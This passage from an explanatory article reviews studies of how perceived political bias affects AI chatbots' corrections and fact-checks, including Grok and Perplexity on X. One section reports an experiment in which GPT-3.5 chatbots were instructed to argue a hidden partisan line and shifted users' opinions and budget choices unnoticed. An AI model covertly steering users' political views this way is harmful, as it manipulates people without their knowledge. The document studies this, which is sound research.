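Everyone in the experiment talked to ChatGPT about their mistaken belief, so the researchers couldn't see what would have happened without the conversation. Some scores would probably have fallen anyway, because the experiment included only people who had agreed with a misconception at least moderately, and some of them would have given a lower answer on another day. People selected for high scores tend to score closer to average the next time, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

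The scoring could make this effect larger, because a person who is undecided between the two statements and picks the other one the second time drops to 0. If 7% of participants, with an average starting score of 3, had switched without being persuaded, the group's average would have fallen by about 0.20.

This would have happened in every group, so the gap of 0.34 points between the control and heavy-warning groups would stay the same. But the real effect of the conversation would be smaller than 1.20, which makes the same gap a larger share of it:

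| Fall without any conversation (assumed) | Real effect in the control group | Attenuation, light warning | Attenuation, heavy warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 23% | 28% |
| 0.06 | 1.14 | 24% | 30% |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 27% | 34% |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 34% | 43% |

Costello and colleagues' results give a rough idea of which row is realistic. They also selected people who held the belief in question, but their control group chatted with the AI about something unrelated. In their first study, belief fell by 1.04% in the control group and 21.43% in the treatment group. In their second, it fell by 2.94% and 19.41%, respectively. If the fall without persuasion made up the same share of the 1.20 points here, it would be between 0.06 and 0.18 points. The heavy warning would then have removed 30% to 33% of the correction's effect, slightly more than the published 28%.

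The experiment also had no group that read that ChatGPT was biased in favour of their own party. It can therefore show that a chatbot corrects people less effectively when they think it is biased against their party than when they know nothing special about it, but not that neutrality is best. A Republican might find a correction more convincing from a chatbot with a conservative reputation, as some Republicans did when Senator Isakson denied the death panels rumour. Alternatively, a reputation for bias in either direction might make people more doubtful.

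*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) did include chatbots from both parties. GPT-4.1 spoke as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with 1,983 Americans about a political issue of their choice. Participants' positions on the issue didn't shift noticeably under any of the four combinations, so a disagreeing chatbot from their own party was no more persuasive than one from the other party. Testing whether allegiance strengthens a correction requires a correction that works, so these results can't replace the missing group. The conversations were about opinions, and neither kind of chatbot changed them.

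### Beyond one conversation

The 28% is the effect of reading a warning, whether or not the reader believed it. Between 76% and 80% of participants could correctly say afterwards what kind of bias, if any, the researchers had mentioned, but some of those who remembered the warning presumably didn't accept it. If only half of its readers believed it and it had no effect on the rest, the loss among those who believed it would be 56%.

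In other ways the experiment may exaggerate the effect of such warnings in everyday life. Participants read the warning immediately before the conversation, and it came from researchers with no obvious political motive. Most people hear claims of chatbot bias from a politician or a partisan news outlet, and may have forgotten them by the time they ask a question. The warning may also have led some participants to think that the researchers wanted them to resist persuasion.

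On the other hand, these participants were paid to finish the conversation. Outside the study, someone who thinks that ChatGPT is biased against their party can close it after one answer or never ask. The drop in participants' willingness to let ChatGPT challenge them again suggests that some would avoid it.

DiGiuseppe and Robison measured beliefs only once after the conversation, so they don't know whether the gap between the groups lasted. Results from other experiments differ on how long AI persuasion lasts. Costello and colleagues found that the effect they measured had not significantly weakened after two months. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that 36% to 42% of the effect on British participants' political opinions remained after one month. If people forget the warning sooner than they forget ChatGPT's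 arguments, the gap could shrink. It could also grow, because regular users would hear the charge of bias repeatedly.

The experiment used one model and asked only about economics, where many people hold beliefs they don't feel strongly about. The estimated effect of the heavy warning was clearly positive for four of the six topics and close to zero for the other two, but there were too few people per topic to tell whether the effect really differed between them. A correction about election fraud or vaccines might provoke more resistance from people who think the chatbot is hostile, since more of them have publicly taken a side on those issues.

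## Chatbots built to lean left or right

DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT was biased but did not change the model's instructions. In a study by He and colleagues, the researchers changed the answers instead, building one chatbot that leaned left and another that leaned right, and did not mention bias to participants. They had 705 Americans use the chatbots to check political headlines. Both chatbots changed how much people trusted the headlines. A chatbot that leaned toward the other side lowered trust in false headlines about as much as one that leaned toward the reader's own side.

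### Two chatbots with different reading lists

Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and could search the web. The researchers limited one to left-leaning news outlets and the other to right-leaning ones, as rated by AllSides, a company that classifies news media by political bias. They also gave each chatbot a matching persona and told it to convey the principles of that side.

Every answer had to begin with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and stay under 300 words. It had to cite at least three articles from the permitted outlets and, where possible, one or two fact-checking services, such as Snopes or Reuters Fact Check. Participants had to ask at least one question about each headline and could ask as many as they liked.

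Nobody told the participants which way either chatbot leaned, but anyone who follows American politics could have worked it out. Participants saw a short list of the outlets each chatbot would use, including The Guardian, MSNBC and Mother Jones for the left one and Fox News, Breitbart and Newsmax for the right one. In the answers, citations of left-leaning outlets carried a blue badge and those of right-leaning outlets a red one.

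The researchers collected 200 headlines from the previous six months, half of them false, and asked 356 other Americans how good each would be for Democrats or Republicans if it were true. They dropped the 43 that favoured neither party, then drew 33 of the remaining headlines for each combination of true or false and left or right.

Each participant rated eight of these headlines on a five-point scale from "completely distrust" to "completely trust", then checked them with a chatbot and rated them again. This is a *within-subjects* design, in which researchers compare people with themselves instead of with a separate control group. In study 1, all 412 participants used one chatbot for four headlines and the other for the rest, in random order. In study 2, another 293 people chose one of the two chatbots and used it for all eight.

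### Right, wrong and inconclusive verdicts

The table shows the average change in trust, in points on the five-point scale.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

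Correct verdicts moved people in the right direction by about a point or a little less. But when a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. People were harder to fool about false headlines, perhaps because many of them already looked implausible.

No group rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some of the change could come from answering the same question again. Repetition can't explain much of the change, because trust in true headlines rose after one verdict and fell after the other. But the chatbots' mistakes weren't random. A headline that GPT-5.1 gets wrong is probably harder to judge than one it gets right, and readers may change their minds more easily about headlines that are hard to judge.

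Mistakes were also uncommon. The left chatbot labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines correctly, and the right one 80% to 86%. Study 1 had roughly 140 cases of a true headline called false and 130 of a false headline called true, estimated from the published test statistics. True headlines were called "unverifiable" even less often, with fewer than a hundred cases in study 1 and a few dozen in study 2, which may be why the effect of that label changed direction between the studies.

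If a chatbot answered only "True" or "False" and its verdicts had the effects found in study 1, it would have to judge about 51% of true headlines correctly to avoid lowering average trust in them. It would have to judge about 37% of false headlines correctly to avoid raising average trust in those.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested an early ChatGPT that fell well short of this. It labelled only 15% of the true headlines as true, and its fact-checks did not generally make participants better at telling true headlines from false ones. By study 1's figures, a chatbot like that would lower trust in true news, whether it labelled the other true headlines "False", "Unverifiable" or a mixture of the two.

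He and colleagues give other reasons why their results were better. The older ChatGPT had no live web search and no special instructions for fact-checking, the headlines in that study varied more in age, and participants saw screenshots of ChatGPT's answers instead of talking to it. The older result is therefore weak evidence about whether people will listen to a current chatbot, but it is a good reason to be cautious about one that can't look things up.

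### How the researchers measured political distance

After the task, participants placed themselves and the chatbots on a seven-point political scale. The researchers used these answers to calculate how far each person was from the chatbot:

chatbot distance = |reader's politics − where the reader places the chatbot|

Someone who is slightly liberal and thinks the chatbot is moderate has a chatbot distance of 1. The distance from a headline works the same way, except that its position comes from the 356 people who rated it beforehand:

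headline distance = |reader's politics − the headline's position|

They had used a five-point scale, which the researchers stretched to seven points to match. If higher numbers mean more liberal on both scales, a headline rated 4 out of 5 becomes 5.5 out of 7, which is 1.5 points from a very liberal reader and 4.5 from a very conservative one.

The regression then estimates the change in trust from the chatbot's verdict, the two distances and their product:

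change in trust = verdict + *a* × chatbot distance + *b* × headline distance + *c* × (chatbot distance × headline distance)

The model also gives each participant a separate baseline, since some people change their ratings more than others regardless of what they read. It includes the product because a chatbot's politics might matter for some headlines and not for others. The researchers fitted the model separately to true and false headlines.

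### Where the chatbot's politics mattered

For true headlines in study 1, *a* was 0.099 and *c* was −0.051, both statistically significant. Each extra point of chatbot distance therefore changed the gain in trust by 0.099 − 0.051 × headline distance. This change was zero when the headline was about 1.9 points from the reader, and beyond that, a more distant chatbot raised trust by less.

| Headline distance | Effect of one more point of chatbot distance | Effect of a chatbot four points away, compared with one at the reader's own position |
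|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.099 | +0.40 |
| 1 | +0.048 | +0.19 |
| 2 | −0.003 | −0.01 |
| 3 | −0.054 | −0.22 |
| 4 | −0.105 | −0.42 |

The bottom row is a considerable loss, given that a correct verdict raised trust in a true headline by 0.93 points on average.

This assumes that the researchers entered the distances in plain scale points. Many analysts first subtract the average from each variable, in which case the turning point would be 1.9 points above the average headline distance. The paper doesn't mention this step, and another of its results makes it unlikely. If the distances were centred, the positive *a* would mean that more distant chatbots did better with a typical headline. In a direct comparison, however, trust in true headlines rose slightly more after people used the chatbot from their own side. The 1.9 figure is still rough because both coefficients have a margin of error.

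Young and de-Wit's model predicts this pattern. A conservative should discount a left-leaning chatbot's "True" when the headline helps Democrats and give it more weight when the headline helps Republicans. The first two rows of the table show this extra weight.

A simpler analysis supports the discount but gives little evidence of a bonus for speaking against one's own side. The researchers divided both distances into thirds and looked only at true headlines that the chatbots had labelled correctly. For headlines far from the reader, the most distant chatbots raised trust significantly less than those in the middle third. For close headlines, the chatbot's distance made no significant difference.

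The chatbots at a middling distance from a person's own politics did best with distant headlines. This does not necessarily favour neutrality, because a chatbot three points from a strong liberal is a moderate, but one three points from a moderate is as partisan as the scale allows.

### False headlines

False headlines are closer to the earlier example of the voter and the tax claim. For false headlines, He and colleagues found no sign that perceived distance from the chatbot mattered, whether or not the headline suited the reader. This fits Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which openly partisan fact-checkers were about equally good at discrediting headlines that readers liked.

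The study probably had enough participants to detect a loss like the 28% that DiGiuseppe and Robison found. For false headlines, 28% of the average effect in study 1 is 0.22 points. If a third of the participants were moderates and individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the margin of error for the difference between own-side and opposite-side chatbots would be about 0.15 points.

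A chatbot's politics matter when it confirms a headline but not when it rejects one, possibly because readers need less persuading to reject a headline. People tend to be sceptical of news they see online, so a chatbot that says "False" only has to give them a reason for doubts they already have. To raise their trust in an unwelcome headline, it has to persuade them to rely on the claim, so the source of the advice matters more.

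He and colleagues suggest that the machine heuristic may have protected both chatbots from suspicion. They also argue that a chatbot's claims are easier to check than a warning label's. Someone who sees a label must rely on the fact-checker's reputation unless they leave the page to read more. A chatbot shows its sources and answers further questions, so people can judge what it gives them and worry less about who built the chatbot.

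These explanations do not easily account for DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, where ChatGPT also gave reasons and answered objections. The obvious difference is that their participants had just read an accusation that the chatbot was biased against their party. A person can notice a row of red badges without inferring bias, but the accusation made the claim of bias explicit.

He and colleagues write that in study 2, trust fell less when a false headline was congruent with the reader's politics. But they report a positive coefficient (0.157), which by their definition of headline distance would mean that trust fell less for distant headlines, possibly because readers already distrusted those and had less room to lower their ratings. Either the description or the sign appears to be wrong. The study 1 result for true headlines relies on the same measure of distance, so the discrepancy needs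 to be resolved.

### Reasons for caution

In study 1, the researchers assigned the chatbots but could only measure how people perceived them, and they did so after the task. A conservative who disliked a verdict might have decided that the chatbot was far to the left. Perceived distance would then be partly a result of failed persuasion rather than its cause.

Comparing the chatbots by their designed lean instead of their perceived lean avoids this problem and gives almost the same result. The researchers measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which pairs every rating in one group with every rating in the other, then subtracts the share of pairs in which the second group's rating is higher from the share in which the first group's is higher. For true headlines, the own-side chatbot's advantage was very small in both comparisons, at 0.11 by designed lean and 0.09 by perceived lean.

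Distance is also correlated with how extreme the reader's views are. On a seven-point scale, a moderate can't be more than three points from any position, so all the larger distances come from people with stronger views. If strong partisans are simply more stubborn about unwelcome news, part of the effect attributed to the chatbot in the regression could be due to their stubbornness.

Participants didn't see the two chatbots as very different. When the researchers compared how far people felt from the opposite-side chatbot and from their own side's, Cliff's delta was 0.29. That would be the result if, for example, the opposite-side chatbot seemed further away in 58% of pairs of ratings and closer in 29%. More bluntly partisan chatbots could have provoked more resistance.

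The fact-checking services probably made the chatbots more alike. A liberal who doubted an answer based on Breitbart and Newsmax could often find Snopes cited in the same answer. Conservatives may have trusted the right-leaning chatbot less because it also had to cite Snopes, which many of them distrust. A company that builds a partisan chatbot doesn't have to include either kind of source.

Above all, trust in a headline differs from a belief that someone already holds. Many participants had probably never seen these headlines and had no reason to defend their first rating, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants already held the beliefs in question. Headlines also tend to report events, which people can check with a web search more easily than they can settle whether trade deficits are bad. These differences could explain why perceived bias reduced the effect so little here but by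 about a quarter in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study.

Neither study included a neutral chatbot. The results show that a chatbot from the other side can correct people nearly as well as one from their own side, but a neutral chatbot might have done better than both.

### An earlier experiment with hidden bias

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compared a neutral chatbot with a liberal and a conservative one. All three ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is from the model family behind the original ChatGPT and is several generations out of date. The researchers told the conservative version to respond as a "radical right US Republican" but to avoid words such as "Republican" and "conservative". The liberal version had equivalent instructions. The 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the experiment didn't know that any of the chatbots might be biased.

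Participants first discussed two obscure topics with their chatbot, one that conservatives tend to support and one that liberals tend to support. The conservative topics were covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve, and a foreign policy that doesn't depend on allies. The liberal topics were an old wildlife protection law and zoning for apartment buildings. About four in five participants began by asking what the topic was.

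Democrats who used the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift towards supporting the conservative topics, compared with Democrats who used the neutral one. On the liberal topics, the conservative chatbot multiplied the odds of a larger shift to the right by about four in both parties. The liberal chatbot moved members of both parties left on the conservative topics but had no significant effect on the liberal ones, probably because the neutral chatbot had already moved people left on those.

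In another task, participants acted as a mayor and divided leftover money among schools, welfare, public safety and veterans. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut schools' share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised schools' share by 5.0.

After the experiment, 54% of participants who had used a biased chatbot said they thought the chatbots had been biased in some way. The others may have missed the bias because, when arguing about the budget, the biased chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but stressed different things. For example, the conservative chatbot talked about keeping citizens safe and honouring veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one talked about a fairer society.

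Fisher and colleagues found that noticing the bias had no significant effect in either task, and concluded that people who noticed it were influenced about as much as those who didn't. If this is right, recognising a chatbot's slant does not protect people from it, and perceived slant does little to weaken a chatbot's corrections.

Their analysis can't really support that conclusion. They added noticing the bias to the regression as a separate term, which tests whether people who noticed it moved further left or right overall, not whether they moved less in the direction the chatbot was pushing.

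Suppose the liberal chatbot moves people who miss its bias one point to the left, the conservative one moves them one point to the right, and noticing the bias halves both effects. People who noticed would end up half a point to the right of the liberal chatbot's other users and half a point to the left of the conservative chatbot's other users. If the groups were equal in size, these differences would cancel, and the regression would show no effect of noticing the bias even though noticing it had halved the chatbots' influence.

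The same objection applies to their finding that people who know more about AI are less susceptible. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people moved further left on the conservative topics, but they may have done so whichever chatbot they used.

Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that noticing the bias wasn't random either. A participant who found the chatbot unconvincing might have called it biased for that reason, and participants weren't asked which way it leaned. The researchers also warn that their sample may have been too small to detect an effect.

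The experiment does show that older chatbots could move people towards the other party's position on subjects they knew little about, without revealing a political allegiance. It is weaker evidence about corrections, because participants were forming opinions and setting priorities. The neutral chatbot can't be compared with the others on persuasiveness, because it had no position to argue for.

### Choosing a chatbot

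In study 2 of the headline experiment, participants saw the two lists of news outlets and picked the chatbot they wanted.

| Participants | Chose the left chatbot | Chose the right chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 88.8% | 11.2% |
| Moderates | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Conservatives | 35.8% | 64.2% |

People were quite willing to learn from the other side's chatbot when they had to use it, but mostly avoided it when they had a choice. Avoiding it may divide people more than disbelieving it does. Two people who get the same correction still move in the same direction even if one trusts it less, but they can move apart if they get different verdicts.

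In study 2, trust in a true headline rose by 1.09 points after a correct verdict and fell by 1.02 after a wrong one. If the left chatbot called a true headline true and the right one called it false, liberals' trust in the headline would rise by 0.85 points on average and conservatives' would fall by 0.26, leaving a gap of about 1.1 points. This estimate assumes that people choose between the chatbots as they did in this study and react the same way to either one. If the researchers assigned the chatbots at random instead, half of each group would get each verdict, so there would be no gap.

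Such disagreements can't have been common in the experiment, since both chatbots labelled most headlines correctly, partly because they had access to fact-checking services. The danger is greater with partisan chatbots without that access.

Choice may still have had some effect. At the start of both studies, liberals and conservatives didn't differ significantly in their trust in true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press. After correct verdicts, there was still no significant difference in study 1, but in study 2 conservatives trusted these headlines slightly less than liberals did. The right-leaning chatbot's lower accuracy can't explain this gap, because the comparison leaves out the chatbots' mistakes. But the gap was small, and the two studies used different people, so something other than choice could be responsible.

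The choices may not be purely political. Three-quarters of moderates picked the left chatbot, which suggests that many people found its list of outlets more respectable, and this may also be why more than a third of conservatives picked it. Participants chose before seeing either chatbot answer a question, and some might have switched after a bad answer if the study had allowed it. The study also offered only two options, so it can't show how many participants would have chosen a neutral chatbot over their own side's.

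## Fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity on X

He and colleagues built their two chatbots for the experiment, so participants had no earlier opinion of either. But on X, Elon Musk's social network, people who get fact-checks from a chatbot have usually heard of its owner. A user who doubts a post replies to it, tags @grok and asks "is this true?" The bot answers in the same thread. Tech Policy Press' *Grok is an epistemic weapon* explains that other people can like, reply to or repost the answer there. Perplexity, an AI search tool from another company, also has a bot that users can tag.

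X is the main place to study a corrector with a political brand outside the laboratory, because Grok's name appears on every answer it gives and Musk has publicly promised to make it less "woke". Researchers can also count the exchanges because they are public, unlike private conversations on ChatGPT.

### How people use the bots

For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected every English-language request for a fact-check that X users sent to Grok or Perplexity between February and September 2025. They found 1,671,841 requests, mostly about politics, economics and current events. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, which implies about 22 million interactions.

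*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found a higher share. It classed 17.8% of a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok, in many languages and from March to May 2025, as attempts to verify something. An AI model judged the purpose of each message, and the difference probably comes from how researchers decide what counts as a request. In this sample, 76.8% of users tagged Grok only once. Some of them must have tagged it at other times that the sample missed, but many users probably know Grok more by reputation than from long experience.

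People sometimes tag Grok to mock the person who wrote a post rather than to get an answer. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 queries from January and February 2026, and the AI model they used for coding classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. The person who wrote the post may therefore first encounter Grok when an opponent uses it against them, and may be less willing to accept its correction as a result.

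### Who asks, and whose posts they ask about

Republicans are overrepresented among the people who ask Grok for fact-checks, and Democrats among those who ask Perplexity. Rand puts the differences at 59% for Grok and 16% for Perplexity. A surplus of Republicans on X could alone explain the Grok figure, but it would also have given Perplexity more Republicans. If both figures compare the number of users from each party, the ratio of Republicans to Democrats is about 1.8 times as high among people who ask Grok as among those who ask Perplexity (1.59 × 1.16). This comparison doesn't depend on the party make-up of X's users.

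This resembles the headline experiment, in which most liberals and conservatives picked the chatbot from their own side. However, Grok is X's own bot and the obvious one to tag, so people can use it without liking its politics. A Democrat who tags Perplexity may just want an answer from a bot that isn't Musk's.

Users from both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, which Rand estimated were about twice as likely to be the target of a request. Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often. The same three researchers had found a similar imbalance in Community Notes, the system in which X users write corrections and vote on them. According to Indicator's *Effects of fact-checking interventions*, 60% of the notes that users proposed between January 2023 and June 2024 were on Republican posts, as were 70% of the notes that other users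 rated helpful.

These figures show that Grok often contradicts the side its owner supports, much as Senator Isakson contradicted his own party when he denied the death panels rumour. A Democrat who thinks Grok leans right therefore has good reason to believe it when it calls a Republican's post false. The figures don't measure the share of all Republican posts that are false, because people choose which posts to question.

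### How far the bots agree

If Republicans and Democrats ask different bots, it matters whether the bots agree. Renault and colleagues compared Grok's and Perplexity's verdicts on posts both had rated, and compared each bot with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts.

| Comparison | Share |
|---|---|
| Grok and Perplexity agree | 52.6% |
| One says true and the other says false | 13.6% |
| Grok's bot agrees with human fact-checkers | 54.5% |
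| Perplexity's bot agrees with human fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Human fact-checkers agree with each other | 64.0% |

In the remaining third of the posts that both bots rated, their ratings differed but didn't flatly contradict each other. The bots did flatly contradict each other on about one post in seven, which is still enough to give the two parties opposite verdicts fairly often.

Newer answers don't look much more consistent. Wack and Warren used a Perplexity model to check a sample of the posts that Grok had rated in early 2026. Where the model could reach a verdict, it conflicted with 16% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 20% of its "false" ones. The 2025 posts had 13.6 conflicts for every 52.6 agreements, a conflict rate of about 21%, or higher if some of the agreements were on mixed verdicts. The two samples are too different for a close comparison.

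Professional fact-checkers disagree about many posts, so a bot could not be expected to match them every time. Grok 4 did as well as the professionals (64%) when the researchers used it through its API, which lets programmers query a model directly. Wack and Warren also cite a September 2026 revision of the paper, with 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers. In that version, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

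The bots do worse in some circumstances. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that, in the first version of the paper, they called true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had judged misleading. It also describes Grok's errors on breaking news, including a false claim that a transgender pilot was responsible for a helicopter crash. Someone who doubts Grok's fact-checks may therefore be thinking of its mistakes rather than its politics.

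### Naming the chatbot

Renault and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans to test whether people believe the answers, which the records from X can't show. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plan before collecting the data. Participants saw fact-checks by the chatbots, and the researchers varied whether participants learned which model had produced them.

The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Disclosing Grok's name led Republicans and Democrats to respond differently to its fact-checks, but disclosing Perplexity's name did not.

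This is close to a pure test of perceived allegiance, because a fact-check by Grok has the same content whether or not its name appears. In the headline experiment the two chatbots wrote different answers from different sources, so a reader who preferred one of them might have been responding to its evidence. A simple calculation separates the effect of the name from everything else:

effect of the name on the party gap = (Republicans, named − Republicans, unnamed) − (Democrats, named − Democrats, unnamed)

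Each term is the average improvement in that group's beliefs. Republicans and Democrats may start with different beliefs and find different claims plausible, which would make them respond differently even to a source they trusted equally. These differences are present whether or not the name is shown, so the subtraction removes them, along with the effect of any slant in the wording. This is useful with Grok because readers in the blind ratings that *AI's Political Architecture* describes thought its answers leaned left.

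Perplexity's name did not split the parties. If they had only been reacting differently to learning that a fact-check came from a named AI, it should have. But failing to find a split is weaker evidence than finding one. If the researchers had divided the participants evenly across two bots, named and unnamed, with equal numbers from each party and one rating per person, each group would contain about 200 people. The study could then easily miss a split smaller than roughly 0.28 standard deviations. Several ratings per person would make the test more sensitive.

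Grok's name may also remind people of its errors, its jokes or Musk's personality, as well as its perceived politics. If Democrats and Republicans thought equally badly of its accuracy, the name would weaken the fact-checks for both and leave the partisan gap unchanged. But if Democrats had heard more about its mistakes, they might discount the fact-checks more because they thought Grok incompetent rather than biased. Rand reports that trust in Grok was also highly polarised, but trust depends on both perceived competence and perceived bias, so this finding doesn't show which caused the split.

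### Whether Republicans gain or Democrats lose

Republicans were presumably more receptive than Democrats when they saw Grok's name, since they also use it more. But the polarised response described in the abstract fits several patterns with different implications. In this table, which uses invented numbers, an unnamed fact-check improves accuracy by 10 points in each party, and naming Grok always creates a 4-point gap between the parties.

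| What Grok's name does | Improvement among Republicans | Improvement among Democrats | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with Republicans | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| Hurts with Democrats | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Does both | 12 | 8 | 10 |

In the first row, a partisan reputation makes Grok's corrections more effective overall and no less effective among Democrats. In the second, it weakens them by 40% among Democrats and strengthens them for no one. The party gap is the same in both rows, but someone deciding whether a chatbot needs to look neutral would draw opposite lessons from them.

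The average effect of the fact-checks also doesn't show whether seeing Grok's name made Democrats learn less. It combines several versions, so it could be large even if Democrats who saw the name learned very little. The attenuation in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment doesn't measure the effect of a name either, because all their participants knew they were talking to ChatGPT and the warnings were added to that. A well-known brand might hurt credibility less than an explicit accusation of bias, or more if people have had years to form an opinion of the owner.

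The politics of the claim could help explain the split. If Democrats who see Grok's name resist its fact-check even when it rates a Republican claim false, that would look more like dislike of Musk than careful discounting of a biased source. If Republicans treat Grok as an ally, its name should help persuade them most when it rates a Republican claim false, as Isakson's party label may have done.

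The experiment shows that Democrats and Republicans can respond differently to a real chatbot's name even without a warning about bias. The Perplexity result suggests that a named chatbot can still correct both parties about equally well if its name has no strong political meaning for them. Rand describes the overall picture as "different political tribes, different AI referees". That fits Grok better than Perplexity, because Perplexity's users on X lean Democratic but the two parties didn't respond differently to its name.

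### From the experiment to real threads

The bot's name is always visible on X, so the version of the experiment that named the model is the realistic one. But people on X come to an answer in different ways. The person who asked chose the bot, and probably trusts it more than a randomly chosen participant would. The post's author had no say in that choice and has an obvious reason to object if the verdict is "false". The experiment's participants most resemble onlookers, who see a fact-check that somebody else requested. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's replies rarely reached anyone but the user who had asked, so onlookers seem to be few.

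Readers may also rely more on Grok's reputation when judging its answers on X than participants relied on chatbots' reputations in earlier experiments, because most of Grok's answers give them no source to check. The chatbots in He and colleagues' study always had to cite their sources, but in Wack and Warren's data, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or included a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence.

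In the headline experiment, a chatbot's perceived politics mattered when it confirmed an unwelcome headline but not when it rejected a false one. Fact-checkers mostly publish verdicts of "false", but Wack and Warren found that, of the 19,042 posts that people asked Grok about and that received a clear verdict, Grok judged 51.4% to be true. If the experiment's result holds on X, Grok's reputation could weaken the effect of many of its answers to Democrats who wrongly doubt an unwelcome claim.

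In their 2026 field research, Wack and Warren did not observe whether users accepted Grok's answers or changed their beliefs. But in a September 2026 survey, they asked 1,000 American adults how often Grok rates the claims it checks as true. The median answer was between 45% and 54%, very close to the actual share, so the typical American doesn't seem to think that Grok debunks everything or approves everything. However, the question covered only the overall balance of true and false verdicts, so someone could answer it correctly and still believe that Grok rates only Republicans' claims as true.

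### Grok and Community Notes

X also has Community Notes, which is designed to get around partisan distrust. Most users see a note under a post only if enough raters find it helpful, and the formula favours notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, so a note needs some agreement across political lines. Grok can post a fact-check without anyone's approval.

Grok is much faster than Community Notes and answers far more questions. Its median response time in Wack and Warren's data was 59 seconds. Of the 29,294 posts in their final sample, 15.6% received a note of any kind and 3.3% had one on display. Displayed notes typically appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok. Grok gave about 30 answers for every post with a displayed note.

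Researchers disagree about whether Grok is replacing Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the three months before Grok's launch on X to predict Community Notes activity without it. In the next three months, requests for notes, the number of contributors, the notes they wrote and their ratings all fell below the prediction. Renault and colleagues also found a substantial fall in new notes and speculated that chatbots may be a substitute for them, but said their paper wasn't evidence that chatbots caused the fall. Three months is a short period on which to base a forecast, and any other change at X around March 2025 could have contributed.

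Bobek and colleagues see Grok and Community Notes as complementary, because Grok's replies did not predict whether a post would later receive a correction from Community Notes. The two findings can both be right, since asking Grok about a particular post may not stop anyone from writing a note on it, even if having quick answers available makes volunteers less willing to spend time on notes in general.

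If Grok displaces the notes, people on X will get corrections more often from a source with a partisan brand and less often from one that needs cross-party approval. This is already the case for true posts that people wrongly doubt, because X displays only notes that flag a post as potentially misleading. In Wack and Warren's sample, contributors wrote 2,981 notes defending posts, and X displayed none of them, although raters marked them helpful more often than notes that flagged a post as misleading (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%).

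## Labelling a fact-check as the work of an AI

People on X can tell from Grok's name which company's bot is correcting them. A platform could instead give fact-checks a label such as "checked by AI" that doesn't name the company. Some researchers hope that partisans would then accept the verdict as coming from a nonpartisan source. In experiments published in 2023, such a label made Democrats and Republicans judge fact-checks more evenly. Later experiments have had mixed results on which side responds to it, and chatbots have been at least as persuasive when researchers passed them off as human.

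### The machine heuristic

The hope that an AI label will make a fact-check more credible rests on the machine heuristic, an idea associated with the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar. Someone who thinks computers are impartial will assume that a computer's fact-check is too, and may not examine it closely enough to notice if it isn't. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, call most chatbots "post-social" because they present as neither Democrat nor Republican, neither urban nor rural. Partisans therefore have fewer reasons to be wary of them.

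In the earlier Bayesian example, a correction lowered a voter's belief to 21% if the voter suspected no bias, but only to 45% if the voter saw a one-in-four chance of bias. If only Republicans suspect human fact-checkers of bias, an AI label that removed their suspicion would close this gap without making the correction any more effective for Democrats.

People also have a less flattering stereotype of machines, which is that they lack human judgement. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, asked 291 American adults about fact-checks by humans or AI. Trust depended partly on whether the system made people think of algorithms as objective and precise, and partly on whether it brought this stereotype to mind. It did so more often when the system judged news by checking the evidence, which is how a chatbot normally corrects someone.

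### A referee for Democrats and Republicans

Myojung Chung, Won-ki Moon and S. Mo Jones-Jang studied how 645 Democrats and Republicans in the United States judged fact-checks credited to AI and other sources. In the experiment, described in the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Using Alternative Sources to Decrease Partisan Biases in the Fact-Checking Process* (2023), each participant read a simulated Facebook post with misinformation about one of the parties, and then a fact-check that found the post false. The label credited the fact-check to human experts, AI, a crowd of users, or human experts working with AI. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy, unbiased and objective the fact-check was.

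An even-handed reader would find the fact-check equally credible whichever party it cleared, so the researchers could measure bias by comparing the two cases:

partisan bias = credibility when the fact-check clears the reader's own party − credibility when it clears the other party

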